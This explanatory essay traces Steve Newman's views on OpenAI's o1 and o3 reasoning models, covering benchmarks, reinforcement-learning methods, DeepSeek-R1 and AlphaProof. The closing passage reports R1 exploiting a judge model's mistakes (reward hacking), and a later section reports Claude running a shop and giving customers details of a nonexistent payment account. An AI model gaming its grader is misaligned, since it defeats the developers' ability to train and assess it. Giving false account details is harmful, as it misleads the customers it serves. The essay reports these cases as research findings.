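# Steve Newman on what OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed about AI progress

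## Steve Newman and the arrival of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In December it announced a stronger one, o3. Both scored far above earlier models on maths and programming tests, and the scores revived an argument about how soon developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes a newsletter on AI, joined that argument in several essays between October 2024 and August 2025. He thought the advance was real but doubted it would carry over to work without clear right answers.

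Newman built software before he began writing about AI. On his newsletter's "about" page, he calls co-founding Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, his biggest claim to fame. At Google he was technical lead on the company's first cross-regional transactional database. He then founded Scalyr, which the security company SentinelOne bought in 2021, and he has started half a dozen other companies with mixed success. He began the newsletter as *Am I Stronger Yet?* and now publishes it as *Second Thoughts*, where he aims to make sense of other people's first reactions to AI news. He is also chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank.

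He also won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for high-school students, and has cited his experience as evidence that doing well in maths contests does not make someone a useful engineer. Posting as snewman on LessWrong, a forum where AI forecasts are widely debated, he recalled that by then he had been programming for close to ten years and had spent far more hours on code than on maths, yet would not have been much use to an engineering team. He had no idea how to plan a project, organise a codebase or work out what a badly written requirements document meant. Almost two and a half years after the first medal, he was still struggling to debug a fairly simple data-structure exercise for a college class. One person's memory is weak evidence about people, and weaker still about machines, whose skills may not develop in the same order. But it explains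 why Newman has never taken a high score in a maths contest as a sign that a system can do an engineer's job.

### His position before o1

Newman told that story in 2023, in the comments under *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between three people who had each spent hundreds of hours forecasting AI: Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Newman argued against Kokotajlo's estimate, which he thought highly unlikely.

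As a test, Newman chose a software project that would take a reasonably skilled engineer one week. He conceded that such projects might account for less than 1% of remote jobs. But he argued that jobs requiring at least that much ability surely account for more than 1%, so an AI that fails at the project cannot do 99% of remote jobs.

Newman saw two obstacles. One was the lack of long-term memory. A language model retains nothing new beyond the text in its current context window, and he did not see how anyone could get through a week of engineering without keeping track of the task and of half-formed ideas about the design. The other was the lack of what he called exploratory work processes. Developers trained models to produce finished work in a single pass, without planning, drafting or revising, and he thought only a very strongly superhuman system could write a week's worth of software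 that way.

Workarounds existed for both. A program could fetch stored notes and paste them into the model's window, a user could prompt the model to reason step by step, and wrappers such as AutoGPT could call a model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Newman thought these too rigid for messy real situations. He did not expect larger models to fix the problem either, because language models had improved so fast by training on vast amounts of text, and there is no comparable stock of day-long or week-long trains of thought, or of difficult debugging sessions. He expected researchers to get there eventually, but four years seemed too short to find the new techniques they would need, refine them and turn them into products.

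Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on memory and exploration, but he already saw significant progress on both and expected more within one to three years. If four years passed without it, he would admit to having been totally wrong about something. He thought the workarounds that Newman dismissed as hacks might work well enough after a few years of tinkering.

They also disagreed about how much of engineering is coding. Newman compared GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to a robot that is decent with a chisel, and argued that nobody should conclude from this that the robot will soon sculpt as well as any human. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. He said he worked in research at OpenAI, where a significant part of the work was coding, including many tasks that GPT-4 could not do but that he expected models to manage within a few years. Newman conceded that Kokotajlo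 had inside data and that he himself had none.

Erdil had suggested that models might lose coherence over long chains of thought. Kokotajlo answered that they did so because nobody had trained them to have trains of thought, a remark that reads differently after o1. He also asked why everything the AI companies would try before 2030 should fail. Newman replied that he would not confidently argue that it would, but he disagreed with Kokotajlo about 2027. Kokotajlo had said that he could quite easily see AGI happening in 2025 and had doubled the interval because projects run late. Newman thought the doubling was too small and cited Hofstadter's Law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's Law. He said only that his intuition was closer to Erdil's about the slower scenarios, in which AGI takes five years or more.

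While discussing a bet, Newman proposed measuring the task length at which an AI coding assistant could independently complete 80% of real-world jobs. Length would be the time a skilled engineer familiar with the codebase would need. A much lower percentage would let a fluky system pass, and a much higher one might require superhuman reliability. He admitted he did not know how to design a target that directly tested memory or exploration.

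Newman was also cautious that year about the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. The researcher Tom Davidson had modelled this with a single number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the cumulative research effort on it doubles. Improvement speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson estimated the chance of acceleration at about 65%. Newman thought r might turn out lower than expected around human level, where models would have less to learn from human-written text and the research tasks that still needed people would be the hardest ones. He gave a hypothetical example in which successive models have IQs of 180, 190 and 195 and never pass 200. He called this possible but did not claim it was likely.

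### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately and produces it one word-fragment at a time. If a problem needs ten steps of working, the model has to solve it without writing them down, unless the user prompts it to show the steps, which are called a chain of thought. Prompting for a chain of thought was already common in 2023, and Newman had listed it among the workarounds.

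OpenAI had the model practise the workaround through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make whatever led to high scores more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement that accompanied o1-preview, the model learned to spot and correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one was failing. The result resembles a search through possible solutions, but no separate search program runs alongside the model. As *o1 A Technical Primer* explains, the search is implicit and takes place in the text the model writes.

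This approach directly targets the exploratory work that Newman had found missing, and it avoids part of his objection about data. Developers do not need a library of recorded human trains of thought if the model can generate its own and a grader can identify which ones ended well. The approach does not help with memory, because once the model has answered, the chain of thought is gone and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are unchanged.

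Longer chains cost more to produce, and OpenAI found that the extra spending bought accuracy at a predictable rate. In the notation of a simple formula, if C is the inference-time compute (the computing power that a model uses while answering), then over the range that OpenAI charted

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. Every tenfold increase in C adds the same b percentage points. So if the first ten points cost ten times the compute, the next ten cost a hundred times the original amount. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a LessWrong post that followed the o3 announcement, describes the relation for o1's results on a maths exam as a constant rate of gain with the logarithm of compute. The line cannot go on for ever, since accuracy stops at 100%. OpenAI reported steady gains from more reinforcement learning as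 well, also on a logarithmic scale.

In a reply to the same post, the writer Gwern argued that outsiders were focusing on the wrong use of all this computing. Long searches when answering a question raise scores quickly at first, then bring diminishing returns. He suggested that the searches were more valuable to OpenAI as a source of training data, because any problem o1 eventually solved could be used to train o3 once someone had cut out the dead ends. Gwern was guessing about what happened inside the company, but his guess would help explain how a much stronger model could follow so soon.

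### The launch scores

OpenAI published results for o1-preview and the full o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) added software engineering results in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, its safety report on the model, which it updated on 5 December. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, collected the o3 figures from the 20 December announcement in *o3, Oh My*. Later models have far exceeded all of these results.

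| Test | What it measures | o1-preview and o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Contest maths, on a 15-question exam for the strongest US high-school students | 44.6% and 74.4% | Solved, though not cheaply, in Mowshowitz's view |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming, on the rating scale used for human entrants | 1,258 and 1,673 | 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair of real reported faults in existing software | 41.3% and 40.9% | 71.7% |
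| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems kept out of public view | About 2% (o1-preview) | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI | Inferring the rule that turns one grid of cells into another | Modest, according to ARC Prize | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, solved about one AIME problem in ten and had a Codeforces rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors. The full o1 beat 89% of them. By one count, o3's rating would have made it the 175th best competitive programmer in the world.

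Compute explains some of these numbers. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% when it took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring system picked from 1,000. The jump on FrontierMath, from about 2% to 25.2%, surprised people who knew the test well. Terence Tao, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, had predicted in November that the problems would resist AI for at least several years. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, the group that launched the test, had expected a 25% score to take about a year longer. Besiroglu also pointed out that about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the hardest student contests and another quarter are research problems.

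SWE-bench Verified is the test closest to Newman's old profession. A model is given a codebase and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes tests it has not seen. The full o1 did no better here than o1-preview, although it had done much better on the maths exam and in programming contests. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran o1 without letting it execute code or use file-editing tools, and thought that better supporting software would probably raise the score. Still, the result fits what Newman had said about his medals. The jump to 71.7% with o3 is harder to reconcile with a simple split between contest skill and engineering, though fixing one described bug is a much smaller job than his week-long project.

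The ARC-AGI result drew the most attention and the most complaints. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had asked in *OpenAI o1 Results* why o1 did well on contest problems but only modestly on these puzzles, which most people find easy. Then o3 scored at or above the 75% average for paid online workers. It had trained on three quarters of the public practice set, and the higher of its two scores required a setting that cost about $3,000 per puzzle. An OpenAI researcher answered that the practice puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training material, and Mowshowitz thought the model deserved credit for learning from a few hundred examples.

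Some people immediately asked whether o3 was AGI. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, said it was not, because it still failed a fair number of simple tasks (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). At that point only safety researchers could apply to use the model, so almost nobody could try it on their own work.

Newman's bar for AGI is much higher than any of these tests. *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025), also posted to LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, defines AGI as AI that could cost-effectively take over more than 95% of economic activity from people, including work in jobs that do not yet exist. He chose that level because it is roughly where world-changing effects might begin. Because new jobs count, an AI would not qualify by taking over today's occupations while people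 moved into others that it could not do. An AI that needs $3,000 to solve a puzzle most people find easy would not meet the cost requirement. Newman wrote the essay in January 2025, after examining o1's maths and coding results in an October 2024 essay.

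## What he thought o1 showed about solving maths and coding problems

Newman explained o1 in his October 2024 essay *Learning to Explore*, which also covered AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. He argued that both systems had improved because their training data showed the path to a solution as well as the solution itself. Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had come from scale, but he thought the new gains came from this kind of data, and that developers now had to work out how to create more of it.

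### Finished work hides the search

Newman retraced how he had solved an Olympiad problem in about 20 steps. A solver does not know at the start which steps will help, so the work is mostly exploration. Good solvers have strategies for exploring, such as trying small examples or restating the problem in another form.

A published proof presents the successful steps and leaves out the abandoned ones, and a finished program doesn't include the designs its author threw away. Newman concluded that a model trained on finished work like this can learn techniques, such as how to factor an expression, but has little chance to learn strategies for deciding what to try next. A larger model trained on more finished work would have the same gap.

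Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek later reached much the same view while building their own reasoning model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them, and that copying them can keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

Newman gave AlphaProof as one of two examples of a way round the problem. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It trained on proofs it had found itself, by searching through possible steps until Lean accepted the result. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system solved a fourth. Together they scored one point short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped mark the answers, called one "non-obvious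 construction" very impressive, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

### What he saw in o1's transcripts

OpenAI published several of o1-preview's chains of thought when it released the model. Newman found them long and laborious, with no advanced strategy guiding the steps. He thought GPT-4o could already take almost any single step, and that the new ability was to keep going, notice a failure and try something else.

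One transcript shows the model breaking a cipher. The prompt contains a coded phrase, its meaning ("Think step by step"), and a second coded message to decode. The model finds that each coded word has twice as many letters as the plain one, so two coded letters must stand for one. It tries several ways of combining them before finding that averaging their positions in the alphabet works. For example, O is the 15th letter and Y the 25th, and their average is 20, which gives T. No step is hard, and there are a limited number of natural ways to combine two numbers.

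Another of Newman's examples is an arithmetic puzzle that o1-preview failed to solve. The solver must combine given numbers to reach 269. Each choice leads to several more, and getting close to the target gives little hint of what to try next, so patience helps less than it did with the cipher.

He also cited results from Blocksworld, a planning test in which the solver moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on 600 problems with three to five blocks, which needed plans of two to 16 steps. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, while the best ordinary language model solved 62.6%. On 110 larger problems, with six to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved 23.63%, and most of its successes came on plans shorter than 28 steps.

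Longer plans offer more chances to make a mistake, but this alone can't explain such a fall. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, a 97.8% success rate on the short plans would imply about 64% on the long ones (0.978 to the power of 20), even if all the short plans had taken only two steps and all the long ones 40. The model was either making more errors per step on the large problems or giving up on them. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected a limit on how much o1-preview could write for each problem, because the length of its reasoning levelled off as the problems grew. If so, the result was partly due to a limit that OpenAI had chosen for its product.

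Still, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem, though not always in the fewest moves. A model that had learned this strategy and could keep track of the blocks should not have deteriorated so quickly. So the result fits Newman's reading, even with a limit on length.

He explained with a rough calculation why grinding runs out. If a solver has *b* plausible choices at each step and the solution takes *d* steps, the number of possible paths is

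N = bᵈ

With two choices per step, a blind search for a 20-step proof has about a million possible paths to cover, and a search for a 40-step proof has about a trillion. No realistic increase in computing power can keep up with that growth for long.

The same formula shows how much a strategy can shrink the search. A solver who can recognise a useful halfway result only has to search for two 20-step paths, about two million possibilities in all. If training improves the solver's guesses enough to cut the effective number of choices per step from 2 to 1.5, the 40-step search shrinks from a trillion paths to about 11 million. Newman's argument depends on how quickly models can learn to guess better, which neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had described in much detail when he wrote.

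### What the training papers revealed

OpenAI has never published a full recipe for o1. The DeepSeek paper, first released in January 2025, is the closest public equivalent, and it supports Newman's account in some respects and weakens it in others.

Guo and colleagues trained an ordinary language model into a reasoning model called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, with no human examples of reasoning at this stage. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program checked the final answers to maths problems or ran the code against tests. The model received credit for a correct answer and for putting its work in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning.

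The training method then compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For example, suppose four of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, and only correctness is rewarded, with 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. A problem the model would solve once in a million tries is useless for training until easier problems have improved its guesses.

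Over about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the AIME maths exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives without anyone showing it how. At one point in training it suddenly began writing "wait" far more often while reviewing its own steps. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, OpenAI's researchers had similarly described backtracking as an ability that emerged in o1.

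Newman was right that this advance did not need a bigger model, since the model that scored 77.9% was the same size as the one that scored 15.6%. He was also right that paths mattered more than finished answers. But he had treated the supply of paths as the new frontier, and DeepSeek found that a model can generate its own paths. The developers had to provide hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power.

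Human-written reasoning still played some part in the training. The original model's training text included a lot of maths and code, some of it with worked reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek also added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, because R1-Zero's was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. These examples made the model's reasoning easier to read, but they were not what made it good at maths. The first version trained on them scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which the researchers blamed on the small number of examples, and more reinforcement learning then brought the score back up.

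AlphaProof's designers used more human material. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and maths. It then learned to imitate around 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Because these proofs were finished, the steps taught technique in Newman's sense. For the exploration that followed, a second model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. A search program tried possible steps, Lean checked the results, and the model learned from the outcomes.

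Lean could check proofs without an answer key, so even a badly translated problem was useful as a statement to prove or disprove. In this case the developers did build the new supply of data that Newman had called for, but it consisted of problems.

The main training run took about 80,000 processor-days on Google's AI chips. Newman's claim that AlphaProof did not depend on scale is therefore right about the size of the model, which had only 3 billion parameters, but wrong about the computing power used for practice. Practice improved the model's guesses, which in Newman's calculation means that it reduced the number of choices worth trying. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulated steps of search, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with vastly more steps.

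For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants, some simpler and some more general, and trained on them for two or three days before returning to the original. Mathematicians do something similar when they are stuck, but AlphaProof's designers built the strategy in rather than leaving the system to discover it. With 12 processor-hours of search per problem, the system solved 43.7% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry. Training on variants raised that to 58.3% but used about a thousand times as much computing. Combinatorics, where problems often depend on finding one clever construction, remained its weak point, at 20.3%.

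### The "many-year project"

Newman expected that extending these methods to longer chains and richer strategies would be a "many-year project". In mathematics it went faster than that.

In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people built it in two months using general-purpose reinforcement learning. Olympiad answers are proofs, which are harder to mark than the single numbers R1-Zero had to produce. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been very good at tasks that are easy to verify, and that evaluating a proof is not trivial.

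The two months leave out the years of earlier work on reasoning models. But Newman made his forecast after o1 appeared, so the fair measure is the time from his essay to the result, which was less than a year. By November 2026, a little over two years after the essay, a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If "many-year" meant that models would need most of a decade to produce very long and difficult proofs, the forecast was wrong. The records are less clear on whether the models succeeded through richer strategies or through better-directed brute effort.

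### Proofs with and without insight

Newman took up that question in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, which he published in his newsletter in August 2025. By then he described the models' results on the very hard FrontierMath problems as arguably superhuman. But he thought the models mostly solved the problems "the wrong way", either by using an obscure theorem that happened to make the problem much easier or by working through a long brute-force answer.

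He acknowledged that a correct answer counts however it is reached, but he thought much of a proof's value lies in what mathematicians learn from finding it. If AI began to settle open problems without giving any insight, people might still have to do the real work of advancing the field. His instinct was that solving problems with insight was more than a short step away for AI, though he admitted that this "could be cope", or wishful thinking.

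The AI proofs of late 2026 include two quite different cases relevant to Newman's view. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Number theorists who have worked through the proof describe it as better than brute force. In *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. It draws partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University pioneered.

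This result counts against Newman's instinct that insight was a long way off. Someone could place it in his first category, since the model drew on its wide knowledge of existing mathematics, but that seems too harsh. Knowing an obscure theorem saves a solver from having to think, whereas here the experts already knew the ideas well but had not seen that they fit together in this way.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself is closer to what he feared. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and announced it on 20 November. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

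The proof came without a readable version. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. The proof is still very valuable, because they had already proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis, and Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that all of this work now stands. Yates, a mathematician, also thinks that producing proofs may stop being the bottleneck in the subject, which would change the role of mathematicians.

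The length does not prove that Claude found the result by brute force. A Lean proof has to spell out steps that a human author would skip, and this one's 17 million lines may contain a few good ideas. Until someone identifies them, Newman's question about insight remains unanswered for this proof.

Hubert and colleagues distinguish competition problems, which use a fixed library of concepts, from research mathematics, which also adds new concepts to the library. They call adding concepts "theory building" and considered it a large step beyond AlphaProof. The quasi-Riemann proof used no new concepts, so it shows that problem-solving with old ones can go much further than experts had thought, but it is not evidence that models can build theories.

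### Programming

Newman's argument also applied to programming, where DeepSeek's early results were less impressive. Between R1-Zero and the finished R1, the model's rating in programming contests rose from 1,444 to 2,029, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, rose only from 43.2% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues explained that they had not used much reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating them takes a long time, which slows the whole training loop. Newman wrote in his August 2025 essay that this sort of training yields roughly one bit of information per attempt, which is tolerable when an attempt lasts a few minutes but very slow when it lasts a month.

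In the same essay, Newman doubted that splitting a large project into subtasks and treating each one as a separate job would work well as a way round this problem. A programmer who finishes a subtask also understands the problem slightly better, and may have found a useful trick for testing or a reason to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does the subtask and then loses its memory of it, the rest of the project can't benefit from what it learned. He added that even where AI had reportedly written most of a program's code, it had worked in small to medium-sized pieces, with people organising and supervising the job.

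## Whether the gains extend beyond problems with checkable answers

Newman's doubts extended beyond long software projects. In his January 2025 essay, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he wrote that o1 and o3 mostly didn't seem better than earlier models at problems without "black-and-white answers". His doubts came from three worries. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can tell good attempts from bad ones, and a lot of valuable work has no reliable grader. Most work is also not encapsulated, Newman's word for a task whose statement contains everything needed to do it. Long jobs also require memory and continuous learning, but a model with fixed weights doesn't gain lasting skill and knowledge while doing a job, as people do.

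A task can raise one of these worries without the others. A chess problem is encapsulated and has a clear right answer. Running a shop produces a measurable profit or loss, but it takes months and depends on facts that nobody has written down. A poem fits in a single reply but has no answer key.

### What people could see in o1

The journalist Timothy B. Lee tested o1-preview within days of its release for the Understanding AI article *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*. It solved every text puzzle he had used on earlier models, but he found it not noticeably better than its rivals at reasoning about language. He suspected that OpenAI had no automated way to produce language problems for reinforcement learning, as it had for maths and programming. Similarly, in OpenAI's own launch comparison, people who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred o1-preview to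 GPT-4o by a wide margin for maths, programming and data analysis, but not for writing.

Julius Simonelli, who read a draft of Newman's January essay, asked how anyone could know that o1 had not improved on tasks without clear answers, since performance on them is by definition hard to measure. He pointed out that poetry has no right answers, but that this doesn't mean a model is bad at it. Newman replied that he was relying on "vibes", since many people said o1 wrote no better than GPT-4o. He also cited OpenAI's statement that o1 was mainly an advance in maths, science and coding, and vaguely recalled tests in other fields on which o1 had not beaten GPT-4o, though he said he could be misremembering.

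Newman conceded that some reports described gains on questions without checkable answers. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, was impressed by o1-pro's answer to a question about Beethoven's music and advances in piano construction. Ball also thought o1-preview was better than any other non-specialised model at advanced and creative legal reasoning. Newman guessed that Ball had noticed a real improvement, but that most of o1's gains were on questions with clear right and wrong answers.

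That doesn't fully answer Simonelli, because if a skill is hard to measure, reports that it hasn't improved are as unreliable as reports that it has. OpenAI's blind comparison is better evidence than Newman's impressions, since people can often pick the better of two essays even when they can't grade either one. But it relied on the raters' taste, and they could prefer a legal argument that reads well but is wrong.

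Another of Newman's examples does little to support the main doubt. An acquaintance had asked o1 and Google's Gemini to help set up a program that would download random files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use an OpenAI model to label whether each one was licensed. Both "failed miserably", though this is one person's experience. Anyone can check whether such a program works, and the request needs almost no outside context. Newman cited the failure to show that results were hit-and-miss even on self-contained tasks.

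Lee's chess test suggests that reinforcement learning on maths and code did not make o1-preview better at every problem with a checkable answer. He gave the models an opening in which White has just left the queen where a pawn can take it. GPT-4o suggested the capture, but o1-preview proposed an illegal move, as it did in other positions. Lee attributed the illegal moves to the difficulty of representing a two-dimensional board in a line of text.

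### Work that does not fit in the question

Lee noticed that all his puzzles contained the necessary information "within the four corners of a relatively short problem statement". People at work often have to remember a conversation from months ago, or realise that they lack a fact and work out whom to ask. Newman gave the example of asking an AI to draft a company's next marketing campaign. The AI would first have to search the company's files for material on the product, the target audience, the brand guidelines and how past campaigns had done.

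He argued that even superb performance on encapsulated tasks would raise productivity only so far, because of a rule from computing called Amdahl's Law. If AI can take over a share *p* of a job and does that share *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a job is handed over to AI and that half gets done ten times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.8 times. Even if that half gets done a thousand times faster, the overall speed-up is still just under 2. The weak point of this calculation is that the share handed over can change. Newman expected people to get better at separating out self-contained pieces of their work, and if they could hand over 90% of a job, the maximum speed-up would rise from 2 times to 10.

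In *GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025), Newman looked at what happened when AI companies and researchers gave models messier assignments. Anthropic and Andon Labs had let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. The model set prices without checking costs and gave customers details of a nonexistent payment account. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that 99% of the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

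GPT-5 did no better in AI Village, a project in which several models work towards a set goal. Told to complete as many games as possible in a week, it spent its playing time on Minesweeper and never came close to winning. It also spent about a day and a half of the five days writing a spreadsheet of scores and trying to share it with the other models. It probably couldn't see the board accurately, so the losses prove little about its reasoning, but Newman was struck that it kept playing a game it was so bad at.

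Profits and wins are easy to count, so a lack of clear answers can't have been the obstacle in either case. Newman blamed a poor sense of priorities and an inability to keep track of key facts over long projects, and he concluded that robust ability in the real world was "still years away". Later models are much better, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode reviewing the year's evidence, still lists AI's struggles to run a business.

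### Learning on the job

Some people have proposed that a model could keep its instructions, its notes and the transcript of its work in its context window instead of learning continuously. Context windows have grown quickly, from 32,000 tokens for the original GPT-4 to 400,000 for GPT-5. Newman doubted in the August 2025 Second Thoughts essay that this would be enough for large projects. Longer windows are expensive, and models could not set memories aside, revive them and merge them as needed, as people can.

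A model may also fail to use material that fits in its context window. Lee generated stories in which people move marbles between coloured jars, then asked models how many marbles each jar held. GPT-4o could handle about 50 moves and o1-preview up to 200. At 250 moves, o1-preview made many mistakes, although each move was trivial and the story filled only a small part of its window.

Newman compared the models to a new employee who doesn't yet know where anything is or whom to ask. People get past this stage, but he thought models did everything "in their first hour on the job". Web search helps only partly. In January he had predicted that a model could look up a new training algorithm and answer questions about it, but would struggle to write code that used it, because it had never practised.

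Learning on the job also requires learning from little data. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, Newman wrote, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving in snow. One reader objected that the teenager's first 15 or so years also count as preparation. That's fair, but the gap remains, because frontier models have also had long preparation, having been trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

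Newman questioned the common view that models can learn from a few examples in the context window. His counterexample was ARC-AGI, whose puzzles each come with only a couple of examples. He thought models should solve these puzzles easily if they could learn new ideas this way, and suggested that examples might only help them recall ideas from training. He admitted that some models now did well on the original test, though not on its successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and that unfamiliarity with pixelated images might explain some of the failures.

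His estimate that reinforcement learning yields about one bit of information per attempt is an upper limit for pass-or-fail marking. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its result conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals one when the model succeeds half the time and only about 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred tries. A month contains about 43,000 minutes, so one month-long attempt takes as long as 43,000 one-minute attempts and still yields at most one bit. Developers can soften this by running many attempts in parallel, and a job that takes a person a month may take a model much less. But the computing cost of each bit still rises with the length of the attempt.

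Newman also questioned the popular idea of getting around this problem by apprenticing copies of a model to every job and then merging what they learn. A copy that had learned accounting and one that had learned therapy would have changed in different ways, and combining them might not work. The accounting copy would also have learned confidential details about clients, which someone would have to remove before the merge.

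The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a different lesson in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn them on the job, so he was puzzled by people who expected AGI soon and also had high hopes for this kind of training.

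### Scoring work that has no single right answer

One good reason to expect the gains to spread is that the habits reinforcement learning rewards in maths, such as checking a step or abandoning a failing approach, are also useful in a legal argument or a business plan. Ball's reports are what we would expect if that were true. Newman took the possibility seriously but didn't claim to know the answer. In August he asked whether a model with judgement in maths or coding would have a head start in messier fields, and whether people can carry judgement from one field to another.

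The other is that a grader doesn't need an answer key. Developers can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a second model score each item. If item *j* has weight wⱼ and score sⱼ, the reward is

R = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For the marketing campaign, the rubric items might be whether the draft addresses the right audience, follows the brand guidelines and avoids an approach that failed last year. The judge only has to recognise these qualities, which is often easier than producing them. A rubric also raises the one-bit limit, since 20 yes-or-no items can convey up to 20 bits. In practice they convey less, because a draft that does well on one item tends to do well on others.

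DeepSeek's R1 offers a partial test. In the last stage of training, Guo and colleagues added general requests to the maths and code problems, and used a model trained on preferences between answers to reward R1's responses to them. R1's scores rose by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on ArenaHard, two tests of how well a model answers open-ended requests, while its maths and coding scores hardly changed. So reinforcement learning can work without an answer key. But language models also score both tests, so some of the gain may reflect those models' preferences.

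The researchers used this reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. When they used it for more steps, the model began to exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. A model that judges essays may give a higher score to an answer that is phrased confidently, which can't happen with a program that checks a sum. Such weaknesses matter more as training continues, which makes it hard to repeat the huge training runs that worked for maths.

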